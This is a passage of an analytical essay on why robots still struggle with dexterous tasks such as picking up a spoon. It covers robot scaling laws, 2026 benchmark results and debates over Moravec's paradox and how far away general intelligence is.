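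Erdil argues against counting evolution as training because the genome is small, holding about 400 megabytes of information by his estimate. If recording the strength of each synapse takes one byte, the whole brain needs 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. Genes also have to build the liver and bones, and humans share many genes with plants.

This argument rules out a complete wiring list, but Erdil accepts that genes can specify some basic instincts, and they may build in other useful behaviour too. A short rule can produce a large, regular pattern of connections. A foal walks within hours of birth, too soon to have learned it from scratch, and human newborns close their fingers around anything that touches the palm. PredVLA's trained controller takes up only about 1.4 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which is small enough to fit in the genome. A child probably starts with more help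 than a robot network with random parameters, but perhaps with less than one that can already recognise spoons.

### More data, larger models or more compute

If robots improve predictably with more training, developers can work out what a given success rate would cost. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, reviewed 327 papers and looked for experiments that had varied the amount of data, the number of parameters or the compute. They described the failure rate with a power law:

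failure rate = (A ÷ D)^α + E

D is the amount of data, A is a constant and E is the part of the failure rate that no amount of data removes. The exponent α determines how quickly failures decline as data grows. If α is 0.217, the median exponent for data, and we ignore E, halving the failure rate takes 24 times as much data. A robot that fails 40% of the time would need 24 times the data to fail 20% of the time, and almost 600 times the data to fail 10%.

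| To halve the failure rate | Increase needed |
|---|---|
| Data | 24 times |
| Parameters | 56 times |
| Compute | 736 times |

The last row is the least reliable. Only one paper had varied compute, and its largest run used 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, thousands of times less than π0.5. Many of the other experiments had only two or three data points, and researchers may be more likely to report scaling results when scaling worked.

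The difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks is probably the most useful result for judging a robot in somebody's kitchen. The average exponent was 0.389 for tasks seen in training and 0.155 for unseen ones. By the same arithmetic, halving the failures takes about 6 times as much data for familiar tasks and almost 90 times as much for unfamiliar ones, though these averages come from only 15 and 27 experiments, respectively.

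Newer work has tested much more data. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), LingBot-VLA's success rates on real robots kept rising as its training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. *EgoScale* reports that its error in predicting human movements fell by nearly the same amount each time the hours of human video doubled, from about 1,000 hours to 20,000. This trend cannot continue forever, because the error cannot fall below zero. NVIDIA, whose researchers took part in the work, says that this error closely tracked success on real robots, and that the full method raised average success by 54% over a model without pretraining.

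DYNA-2 covers the widest range. According to topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, its average score on 14 tasks was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. The shortfall from a perfect score fell from 80 points to 47 as the data grew a thousandfold, an exponent of only about 0.08. The company describes the improvement as smooth, which is true only of the average. The model scored 0% on turning a key in a lockbox at every data size up to 100,000 hours, and 90% at a million. The average trend is therefore a poor guide to when a robot will learn a particular task.

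Lower prediction errors can also lead to only small gains in task success. In *EgoStudy*, success rates on simulated kitchen tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for a vision-language-action model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for a world-action model when the amount of human video increased a hundredfold. With 240 trials per model, differences of that size could be due to chance.

Variety seems to matter at least as much as quantity. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their mixture of human videos with a similar amount from a single collection, wrist errors were 2.8 to 5.7 times as high. The robot data also differed between the two conditions, so variety may not explain the whole difference. Generalist AI also found that the quality and diversity of its data mattered more than the volume. A toddler's practice is very varied, with dozens of objects an hour.

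Larger models help if there is enough data to train them. Generalist AI reports that a model with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early as it trained on the company's data, while models with 6 and 7 billion continued to improve. The company says that language models stalled in the same way at only around 10 million parameters, and it sees the difference as an echo of Moravec's paradox, the idea that dexterity requires far more computation than abstract reasoning. That is a lot to conclude from one company's experiment, because the size at which a network stalls probably depends on how much varied data it has to learn from. A network too small to learn from recordings of thousands of homes and factories could still be more than large enough to learn to pick up a spoon.

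The *ScaleVLA* results suggest that better vision-language models can improve robots, contrary to Michael's argument that they would not necessarily help because small ones can already identify the objects on a table. Under the same training setup, the version built on the 552-billion-parameter model succeeded in 45.1% of attempts on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks that differ from those in training. Versions built on smaller models, starting at 2 billion parameters, succeeded in at most 31.3%. The larger models may also have had better data or newer designs, so size may not be the only reason.

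More training may also reduce the practice a robot needs for each new task. In August 2026, Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that a robot could watch a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and then perform the task with no further training. Its success rate averaged 59% over ten short tasks and rose to 83% after brief training on five minutes of demonstrations per task. By then, GEN-1.5 had been training continuously for more than eight months.

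## What robots can and cannot handle in 2026

By 2026, robots could pick items out of warehouse storage with over 99% reliability, but no general-purpose robot had publicly cleaned a whole kitchen or cooked a plate of pasta. Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works* (February 2026). Their review excludes robots that follow a fixed script or are remotely controlled by a person, and therefore most of the robots now working in factories. Later results have mostly changed what is known about tasks a robot has never practised.

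### Four measures of performance

The success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. Speed is how long the robot takes compared with a person on the same job. Transfer is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. The fourth measure is how long the robot runs without help. *Introducing PhAIL*, the announcement of a public test of robot arms, defines this as the average time between failures or human assists.

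A high success rate does not guarantee that a robot can work unattended for long. A robot that misfolds one towel in a hundred can still work all night, because a bad fold doesn't stop it from starting the next towel. If it jams that often, somebody has to stay nearby to clear the jams.

Rivière and Denain looked at success, speed, cost and transfer, and placed each task at one of five stages between early research and commercial production. The table gives their findings for eight tasks that involve handling objects.

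| Task | Stage | Success | Time taken, compared with a person | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking | Production | over 99% | about the same | Thousands of item types, in a fixed workplace |
| Sorting packages | Works in the lab | about 95% | 4 times as long | Not shown |
| Folding laundry | Works in the lab | 75% to 95% for clothes, 99% for napkins and towels | 1.7 to 20 times as long | New homes and garments |
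| Tidying a bedroom | Works in the lab | Often fails on the first try | Much longer | New homes and items |
| Inserting keys, laces and other small things | Serious limits | 40% to 83% where known | 3 to 5 times as long | Not shown |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Serious limits | Unclear | 1.4 to over 4 times as long | Some new homes |
| Cooking | Fragments only | Unclear | about twice as long | Not shown |
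| Assembling furniture | Fragments only | Unclear | Unclear | Not shown |

The warehouse figure comes from interviews with roboticists, who said reliability may be as high as 99.9%. That figure is plausible because companies already pay for these machines. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, is a fixed arm that takes items from storage pods and stows them in compartments, in an area without people. It calls a person on the rare occasions when it can't handle an item.

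Dyna Robotics has the best evidence that a robot can work for a long time without help. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human intervention and a 99.4% success rate, or about five bad folds. Rivière and Denain put its speed at roughly 60% of a person's. That may be too high, because the robot took about 102 seconds per napkin, and a person would then need a full minute, which seems slow. In paid work, Dyna's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% were acceptable. But napkins and towels are flat and nearly identical. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success with T-shirts and shorts and 75% with harder clothes such as jeans, which took its robot at least ten times as long as a person.

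The furniture and cooking demonstrations cover much less of the job. A robot at Berkeley held the planks of a simple shelf in position while a person drove in the screws, and the last plank had special handles to make it easier to grip. Other robots have grilled meat, cooked shrimp and made an omelette, but in the grilling demonstrations people had already peeled and cut the ingredients. No robot had learned a new recipe from a few examples by building on what it could already cook.

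Most robots that handle objects take 3 to 10 times as long as a person, though the battery maker CATL says its humanoid factory robots plug connectors into battery packs at human speed, with 99% reliability. Rivière and Denain think speed is not the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. But a robot that takes four times as long as a person would do only five hours' worth of human work in that time, less than a person does in an eight-hour shift. Speed matters less at home, because the owner can leave the robot to work unattended.

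People still help many working robots remotely. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from two companies that use its models. Ultra's robot packed orders in a customer's warehouse for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of the time and the shift lasted eight hours, people were in control for about 17 minutes. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and adding Weave's own recordings to the model's earlier training halved the human interventions per load. The companies measured these results themselves, but in real businesses.

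### Tasks the robot has not practised

Rivière and Denain concluded in February that the main obstacle to wider use was transferring skills to new tasks and places. In most demonstrations, the robot did a task it had practised, often in the same place. Laundry and tidying were the exceptions. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 could fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and π0.5, trained on data from around 104 homes, could tidy bedrooms in other homes.

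Doing a new task is harder for a robot than doing a familiar one in a new bedroom. In April, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) claimed some success with new tasks. The company said that the model performed as well as versions trained for one task, could use unfamiliar kitchen appliances, and could make a new robot fold laundry without any laundry recordings from that robot. It called these "first signs" of recombining old skills to solve new problems. GEN-1.5 followed in August, with its 59% average after watching a single demonstration.

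The most informative figures come from a test that LiberAI (2026) published in November. GPT-6 proposed 60 tasks, and the company's Liber-0 model attempted each one ten times. Liber-0 had trained on human video and some robot data, but not on robot demonstrations of those tasks.

| Kind of task | Success rate over 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Picking something up and placing it | 63.5% |
| Other handling | 34.0% |
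| Difficult or long tasks | 10.5% |

The company tested its own model, but GPT-6 proposed the tasks, which left less room for choosing easy ones. Picking up a spoon is in the first group, where the robot failed more than a third of the time.

The 36% average over all 600 trials is not very informative by itself, because a different mix of tasks would have changed it. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports the widely quoted Stanford AI Index figure that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. That figure also depends on which tasks are included. LiberAI's failure rate for its hardest group was similar, but in folding towels, also a household task, Dyna's robots produced an unacceptable result only 1% of the time.

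### The Robot Olympics

The chores on which Physical Intelligence trained its model, including the key and the peanut butter sandwich, came from an outside challenge. Benjie Holson had proposed a "Robot Olympics" of five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. The table shows the best medal the company claimed in each event.

| Event | Best task completed | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
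| Doors | Gold: go through a self-closing door | The robot has to hold the door open while it passes through |
| Laundry | Silver: turn a sock inside out | The gripper is an awkward shape for it |
| Basic tools | Gold: unlock something with a key | The robot has to turn the key round without putting it down |
| Fingertips | Silver: pick up mess with a dog-waste bag | The edges of the bag stick together |
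| Slippery things | Gold: wash a greasy pan | Grease, water and a wet sponge |

The robot needed about eight hours of data for the sock task. It missed two gold medals more because of its hand than its software. It could not hang up an inside-out dress shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and it could peel an orange only by using a metal tool, which was against the rules.

The average success rate was 52%, but the robot completed an average of 72% of each task. If successful attempts count as 100% complete, the failed ones must have averaged

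(72 − 52) ÷ 48 = 0.42

or 42% of the way through. Many failures therefore probably came well into the task, after the robot had already done several things right. Physical Intelligence says the trained models were often inconsistent, and that it had not done everything possible to raise the success rate. The comparison model without earlier robot training completed only 9% of each task on average.

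The company thinks making the sandwich, a silver-medal task, was harder than using the key. The robot had to scoop peanut butter with a knife and spread it without pressing too hard. Holson says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he expected both tasks to need force sensing and "wildly underestimated" what a simple gripper and cameras could do. Training for such a task takes hundreds of demonstrations.

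These are impressive results for a few hours of data per task, but they are weak evidence of transfer. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks. The robot also took about five times as long as a person.

### How small failure rates add up

A robot that rarely fails at any one step can still fail often at a whole chore. Suppose that fetching a spoon and laying it beside a plate takes ten steps, such as opening the drawer, finding the spoon and gripping it, and that each step succeeds 95% of the time. If one failure ruins the attempt and the steps fail independently, the chance of success is

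0.95^10 = 0.60

or about 60%.

| Success per step | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

If a typical Robot Olympics task had ten steps, a 52% success rate would mean that each step succeeded almost 94% of the time. A robot that looks competent in a short clip can therefore still be too unreliable for a long job.

Retries help a lot if the robot notices its mistake. With one extra try at each step, a 95% success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and a ten-step task succeeds 97.5% of the time. This assumes the second try is as likely to work as the first, but a robot that misjudges a reflection will probably misjudge it again, and a spoon that falls behind the cooker is out of reach. Retries are especially limited in cooking, because some mistakes, such as burning the onions, can't be undone.

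By contrast, each napkin Dyna's robot folded was a separate task. At a 99.4% success rate per napkin, the robot had only about a 0.6% chance of folding all 850 correctly, but a bad fold affected only that napkin and the robot carried on. This is one reason robots do better in warehouses and laundries than in kitchens, where one step often depends on the last.

### Spoons, forks and knives

Cutlery is still a weak point in household demonstrations. Figure's humanoid loads and unloads a dishwasher, but Rivière and Denain found that it handled only larger items such as glasses, bowls and plates, not forks or knives. Sunday, another robot company, showed its robot handling cutlery and claimed it could do so in unfamiliar houses. The robot took at least four times as long as a person and was still at an early test stage. Physical Intelligence's sandwich robot used a knife after training on that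 task. Rivière and Denain give no success rate for handling cutlery for any of these robots.

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) provides an independent measurement for spoons, though the spoons were wooden. It tested four models on the same robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. The robot had to move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries one at a time from one bin to another. None of the models could do the job without further training, so each learned from the same 449 demonstrations, which lasted about 13 hours in all, nearly six of them with spoons. The person supervising each trial did not know which model was running.

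A person steering the same arm needed an average of 10.5 seconds per object, while the two best models, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, needed about 77. These averages include failures, because Arkhangelskiy counted each object the robot could not recover as 240 seconds. No model exceeded 19% of the steered arm's pace on any of the four objects, so even the best result with spoons took more than five times as long. He also gives a human pace of about 2.7 seconds per object, apparently for people using their own hands, which is nearly 30 times as fast as the best models.

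The best models moved only about half the objects within 30 seconds. π0.5 dropped 4.2% of objects outside the work area, or about one every half hour at its average pace. When the outside camera and the destination bin were on opposite sides of the table, the other bin blocked part of the camera's view and GR00T's completion rate fell from 58% to 36%, though a person would hardly notice the different layout.

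A steel teaspoon on a table is probably harder for a robot to handle than a wooden spoon in a bin. Many depth cameras work out distance by matching the same point in two pictures. On polished metal, that point may be the reflection of a lamp, so the camera calculates the wrong distance. A thin handle also makes the spoon harder to detect. If the handle is 2 millimetres thick and the camera's error is 3 millimetres, the spoon can be indistinguishable from the table in a map of distances, although it may still be visible in the colour picture.

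A spoon lying on a table also gives a robot very little to hold. A gripper that comes straight down and pinches the handle from the sides has 2 millimetres of metal to press against. If its fingertips stop 1.5 millimetres above the table for safety, they overlap the handle by half a millimetre. People push a fingernail under the handle, slide the spoon to the edge of the table, or press on the rim of the bowl to tip the handle up. A robot could learn the same techniques, and soft fingers that can safely touch the table would also help.

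### Company demonstrations and independent tests

When a company tests its own robot, it chooses the task, the setting and usually the number of trials, which is often too small to measure the success rate precisely. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* gives the example of a robot that succeeds in 90% of 70 trials. Its true success rate could plausibly be between 80.5% and 95.9%. With 1,030 trials, the range narrows to between 88.0% and 91.8%. Arkhangelskiy looked at 13 well-known papers on robot models and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was most common. If a robot succeeds in 70% of ten trials, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 89%.

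Simulated tests can run thousands of trials cheaply, but many models are trained and tested in the same simulated scenes. NVIDIA points out that a model may then score highly just by memorising the setup. Some of these tests require so little sensing that PredVLA succeeded with its cameras and joint sensors switched off.

Newer shared tests are designed to make memorising harder. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 42 simulated tasks and 18 on real robots, with a public ranking run by a non-profit foundation. Some simulated scenes contain up to 25 distracting objects. In one memory task, an object passes on a conveyor belt and disappears, and the robot must later pick out another of the same kind. Outside teams can run their models remotely on standard robots with the same lighting and layout.

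A ranking on such a test still depends on the mix of tasks. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, briefly led the simulated part of RoboDojo, ahead of specialised robot models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that the model did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movement, while the best specialised models showed the opposite pattern. A couple more precision tasks might have put another model first, and RoboDojo now ranks the two kinds of model separately. People can also exploit the rules. According to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams that volunteered to judge models for another shared test, RoboArena, often left their assigned comparisons unfinished.

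General-purpose models do much worse when they have to control a whole humanoid body. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis tested nine of them on a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that all nine earned full marks for walking through a warehouse. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total, and no model got any laundry into a washing machine. Whenever the robot succeeded in putting a box on a shelf, it pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts over ten tasks, which included playing a toy piano.

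Some of this weakness comes from the way the model controls the robot. In a separate test by the evaluator Robocurve, Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright, which a person could do in a few seconds. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. With new control software that let it send several commands per reply, it succeeded every time and typically took 4 minutes. The model's average computing cost fell from $164 to $13 per attempt.

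A general-purpose model can also leave the movement to a specialised one. Anthropic found that language models handled objects far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model than when they controlled the arm directly. The specialised model usually did even better unsupervised, but the strongest language models helped it with tasks it could not do alone.

The robot maker AGIBOT (2026) reported that 526 teams from 27 countries entered its contest that year, which began in simulation and ended with a final on real humanoids in Vienna. More than 100 teams beat the organisers' baseline. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August, a robot ran the 100 metres in less time than the human world record, though a robot built to win a race may be no better at other tasks. Understanding Robots notes that the runners stopped by hitting a barrier, and that one caught fire.

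The strongest American robot models have had almost no independent testing. Understanding Robots names GEN-1.5, DYNA-2 and Skild AI's S1, all known mainly from their makers' videos and posts. Physical Intelligence is a partial exception, because it released π0 and π0.5 for anyone to run. Penn's PAL Lab tested an early version on its own arm and was "largely impressed", as it reported in *Evaluating π0 in the Wild*. π0.5 dates from April 2025, so its results in *PhAIL* probably understate what the company's newest models can do. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering those newer models through a trial service with a waiting list, which should let outsiders test them on their own robots.

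## What the gap suggests about the distance to general intelligence

People who conclude from clumsy robots that general intelligence is far off usually make one of two arguments. Some argue that if matching a toddler's control of her hands takes so much computation, matching her whole mind must take far more than any computer we can build could provide. Others argue that a machine that can't reliably pick up a spoon lacks something all intelligence depends on. Either argument could be wrong even if the other is right.

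The hardware argument has an initial weakness, because by the central estimates a robot performs fewer operations per grasp than a child. But matching the computing power of the whole brain may still be out of reach, and Moravec made a forecast about this that is now old enough to check.

### Moravec's hardware forecast

Moravec wrote at the start of *Power and Presence* that "the arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." In 1998 he expected home computers to reach 10^14 instructions per second, his estimate for the human brain, before 2030. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once a computer that powerful cost about $1,000. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how he arrived at the 2030 date.

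| When he made the forecast | Brain's operations per second | Machine that would match it | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold in 25 years. The last tenfold increase came from scaling up the retina by volume instead of neuron count. His predicted date hardly moved after the 1980s, because computers were getting cheaper faster than he had expected.

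The forecast came roughly true, a few years early. According to Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, a fast personal computer then ran at 1,000 MIPS, so it had to become 100,000 times faster, which takes about 17 doublings. That would have happened by 2017 if speed had kept doubling every year, as he reports it did in the 1990s, or by 2033 if it had doubled every two years, as in earlier decades. The RTX 4090 graphics card came out in 2022 at about $1,600, or a little under $900 in 1998 money. It performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and about twice that with 16-bit numbers. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, speed doubled about every 16 months.

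This comparison overstates the card's usable speed, since StarVLA got only about 24 trillion FLOP/s out of it. The card also has far too little memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each synapse, or 100 terabytes, and expected memory to keep pace with speed because it always had. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, about a four-thousandth of Moravec's figure.

Moravec still thought that computing speed alone should be enough to make robots useful. He described four generations of "universal robots", each with the computing power of a more advanced animal than the last.

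| Generation | MIPS | Comparable animal | What the robot should manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, perhaps by 2010 | 5,000 | Lizard | Almost any simple chore, if someone writes the program |
| Second | 100,000 | Mouse | Getting better at a job with practice |
| Third | 5 million | Monkey | Rehearsing in simulation and learning by imitation |
| Fourth | 100 million | Human | Abstract reasoning about what it sees and does |

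By the same conversion, Nvidia's Jetson Thor peaks at 250 million MIPS. That is two and a half times Moravec's figure for a person and 50,000 times the power of his first generation of robots, yet no robot in 2026 can do nearly every simple chore. The third generation looks more like a success. A StarVLA grasp uses just under 4 million MIPS, and some current models predict what will happen next. GEN-1.5 learned short tasks from one demonstration, though it failed about four times in ten.

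Moravec said he would be wrong if robots still lacked some human skill once their computers could match the brain. It is too early to test that claim, because matching the brain may take 10^15 operations per second or more, and he always expected skill to arrive later than hardware. In 1998 he pictured human abilities as a landscape slowly flooded by rising water, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to reach the peaks in about another fifty years. The heading of *Rise of the Robots* predicts that machines will start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

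He also had a reasonable explanation for the slow start. From 1960 to 1990, the computers available to AI researchers stayed at around 1 MIPS because falling prices went toward giving more people their own machines. But that explanation no longer applies to simple chores. The robots he expected in 2010 are at least 16 years late, even though computers are now far faster than he thought the robots would need. The date when hardware becomes powerful enough for a skill is therefore a poor guide to when robots will have it.

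### Forecasts from a lifetime of computation

A brain has to learn too, so some forecasters ask when training an AI will take as much computation as a human brain performs while a person grows up. Erdil estimates that the brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP in the first 30 years of life.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used a lifetime's computation as one of several reference points for estimating when AI might transform the economy, but gave it little weight. The reference point at the other extreme was the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, around 10^41 FLOP. Choosing one over the other changes a forecast enormously, and knowing how fast a brain computes doesn't help us decide which to use.

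Training Grok 4 took 50 to 5,000 times the lifetime compute figure, and the model still isn't better than people at everything. That fits Erdil's view that the brain must have better algorithms, at least for some tasks.

He expects the brain's advantage to be greatest in old skills where being better helped animals leave more offspring. The skill must be old because natural selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance, which can decide whether bacteria live or die, can take hundreds of generations to become common in a laboratory. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Basic communication is old, but being good at it is little use among animals that can't understand you. Abstract reasoning is too new. Language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer questions about them, so the brain's algorithms are not better at everything.

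Erdil suggests that picking up a spoon seems easy because people judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than everyone else. Some mathematicians are ten times as productive as others, so mathematics seems hard, while nearly everyone is good with a spoon. He takes the small differences in people's skill with a spoon as a sign that evolution has already made everyone very good at it.

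The argument is more convincing for language than for manipulation. Language models have had more computation and more data than any person, so a shortage of either probably doesn't explain what they still do worse. Robot models have had much less of both, and their recordings usually left out touch. Robots might therefore have worse algorithms, worse data, or both, and comparing their computation with that of a human lifetime can't show which.

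### How one better algorithm could change the forecast

Byrnes thinks the missing algorithm would need very little hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gives a 75% chance that, a few years after people learn how to build an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run it at human speed. When he wrote this in January 2023, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a machine at human parity, 3,000 times Byrnes's upper bound.

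He argues that a brain with 100 trillion synapses could fit into so little memory because most synapses store very little that is new. He guesses that a tenth of the cortex holds the sort of knowledge found in a language model of 2022, which he thinks would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. Learning 100 bits every second for 25 years gives about the same total. The brain would have 1,000 synapses for each bit, partly because every small patch of the visual cortex has to learn separately to detect edges, while a program can use one edge detector across the whole image.

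In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. One RTX 4090 can't hold 100 gigabytes, but five could. He thinks that if his estimate is badly wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some important principle the brain uses and make up for it with more computing power.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects that today's language models will never reach general intelligence and that a different kind of algorithm, closer to the brain's, will get there suddenly. Once the new method does anything impressive, he thinks it might need no more than 30 person-years of further work, and at most about two years, to surpass people at nearly everything. It would need a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. He thinks general intelligence is probably 5 to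 25 years away.

A person who tries a new remote-controlled robot gets much better at it within hours, without any redesign of their brain. Byrnes argues that a general AI would likewise work out for itself how to use whatever body it had, so on this view robotics is not a separate problem. But the comparison leaves out the decades an adult has spent handling objects, experience that a new AI would have to get somewhere.

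Byrnes expects the new method to go from a blank start to adult ability in perhaps two weeks. A person takes 20 years, so the system would have to learn about 520 times as fast. A program can think that fast with enough chips, but physical events, such as a spoon falling, don't speed up. The system would need either a very accurate simulation or about 520 robots that pool what they learn. Both are possible, but friction is currently hard to simulate, which would matter a great deal for the first option.

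The efficiency gap itself gives no date. Suppose that present methods need 10,000 times as much training compute as a better algorithm would. If developers can only close the gap by spending more, and the compute they use grows fourfold every year, it will take

log 10,000 ÷ log 4 = 6.6 years

At 1.5-fold annual growth, closing the gap would take about 23 years. But if somebody finds the better algorithm first, developers already have enough computers to run it. A larger gap means a longer wait if progress depends on steady growth, and a bigger jump if the algorithm comes first.

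The main dispute is whether such an algorithm exists. The evidence for it is that the cortex has much the same structure throughout, that its design fits into a small genome, and that the brain that evolved on the savannah also produced farming and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple core of intelligence exists and that language models don't have it. Sceptics reply that somebody would have found it by now, given the money at stake. Byrnes answers that some simple ideas come late, such as wheels on suitcases, and that a short solution can still be hard to find.

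That reply is also consistent with a long wait, because a short solution might take another century to find. The brain shows that an efficient design is possible, but not how close anyone is to discovering it. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it, though the process wasn't aimed at intelligence.

*contra yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* argues against a sudden jump on the grounds that brains are already reasonably efficient and progress is mostly smooth. A commenter objected that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jump that occurred from other animals to humans. Another commenter expected better software to bring a tenfold to thousandfold improvement before slow hardware changes became necessary, with perhaps a hundredfold improvement in 6 to 12 months. That would be fast, but slow enough for people to notice. Nobody has much evidence, so a forecast that rules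 out either a long wait or a sudden advance seems overconfident.

### The case that intelligence rests on the body

The argument from skill goes back to Moravec's explanation of his own paradox. In a passage of *Mind Children* quoted in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he wrote that the parts of the brain for sensing and moving contain a billion years of experience of the world. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because this older knowledge supports it. In his view, abstract thought might be less than 100,000 years old, and it seems difficult only because people haven't had time to get good at it.

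Moravec illustrates this with arithmetic. When a person does a long calculation, billions of neurons built for seeing and moving together process about one digit a second. If an engineer could rewire them into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, the brain would calculate a million times faster than an early computer. The first computers seemed like giant brains because people compared the two at arithmetic, which brains are badly designed to do.

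The claim that reasoning depends on evolutionarily old skills, such as perception and movement, is much stronger than the claim that those skills are hard to copy. It implies that a machine without them won't reason well. Moravec's four generations of robots reflect the stronger claim, because he put abstract reasoning last, after the robot had learned to simulate its surroundings. He pointed out that the symbols in a medical diagnosis program mean nothing until a doctor connects them to a patient. A robot that could simulate the physical world would make that connection itself.

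Brooks took a similar position in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), arguing that researchers should start with simple robots that sense and act, so that whatever they later think about is tied to the real world. His present doubts about language models are slightly different. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, he says that when people see an AI do one thing well, they assume it is competent at everything related. A person who speaks fluently can usually reason too, so people expect the same of a fluent program. He thinks a humanoid body misleads them in the same way, by suggesting that the robot can do what a person can.

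Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He has long argued that text carries too little information about the world, and that a small child learns an enormous amount by looking. The quantities are at least comparable. If each of the two million fibres from a toddler's eyes carries one byte a second, then over 8,000 waking hours she receives

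8,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 = 5.8 × 10^13 bytes

A language model trained on 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, receives 6 × 10^13 bytes of data. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason, so the large amount of visual data that sighted children receive can't be essential. Blind children still move and touch things, so their example counts more against LeCun's emphasis on vision than against the general idea that a mind needs a body.

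### Narayanan's objection

In January 2026 Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that the paradox mostly reflects which problems AI researchers choose to study. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing noughts and crosses, and nobody publishes papers about them. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script, and serious researchers mostly avoid them. That leaves tasks that are easy only for people, which make good tests of progress, and tasks that are easy only for computers, which make good products.

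An invented example shows how strong this effect can be.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 1,000 tasks | 50 tasks |
| Hard for people | 50 tasks | 1,000 tasks |

About 95% of the 2,100 tasks are either hard for both people and AI or easy for both, but this is true of none of the 100 tasks that researchers find interesting. Someone who reads only about those 100 will conclude that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, when in general what is hard for people is also hard for AI.

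Narayanan also thinks Moravec was wrong about reasoning. The programs Moravec praised, such as STRIPS, a 1970s program that planned how to stack blocks, worked only in small worlds with fixed rules and broke down outside them. He suggests that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine can learn without everything animals learned earlier. This is close to the stronger of Moravec's claims, but Narayanan draws a different lesson from it: he doubts that AI will soon be superhuman at open-ended work such as law or science, where it can't try millions of answers and immediately find out which are right.

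He is just as sceptical that robotics must stay hard. Computer vision was once a standard example of the paradox, until neural networks suddenly became good at recognising objects around 2012. Most of the ideas behind that breakthrough already existed when Moravec published his book. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to rely on the paradox for reassurance that robots won't take manual jobs soon.

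### Mathematics and housework in 2026

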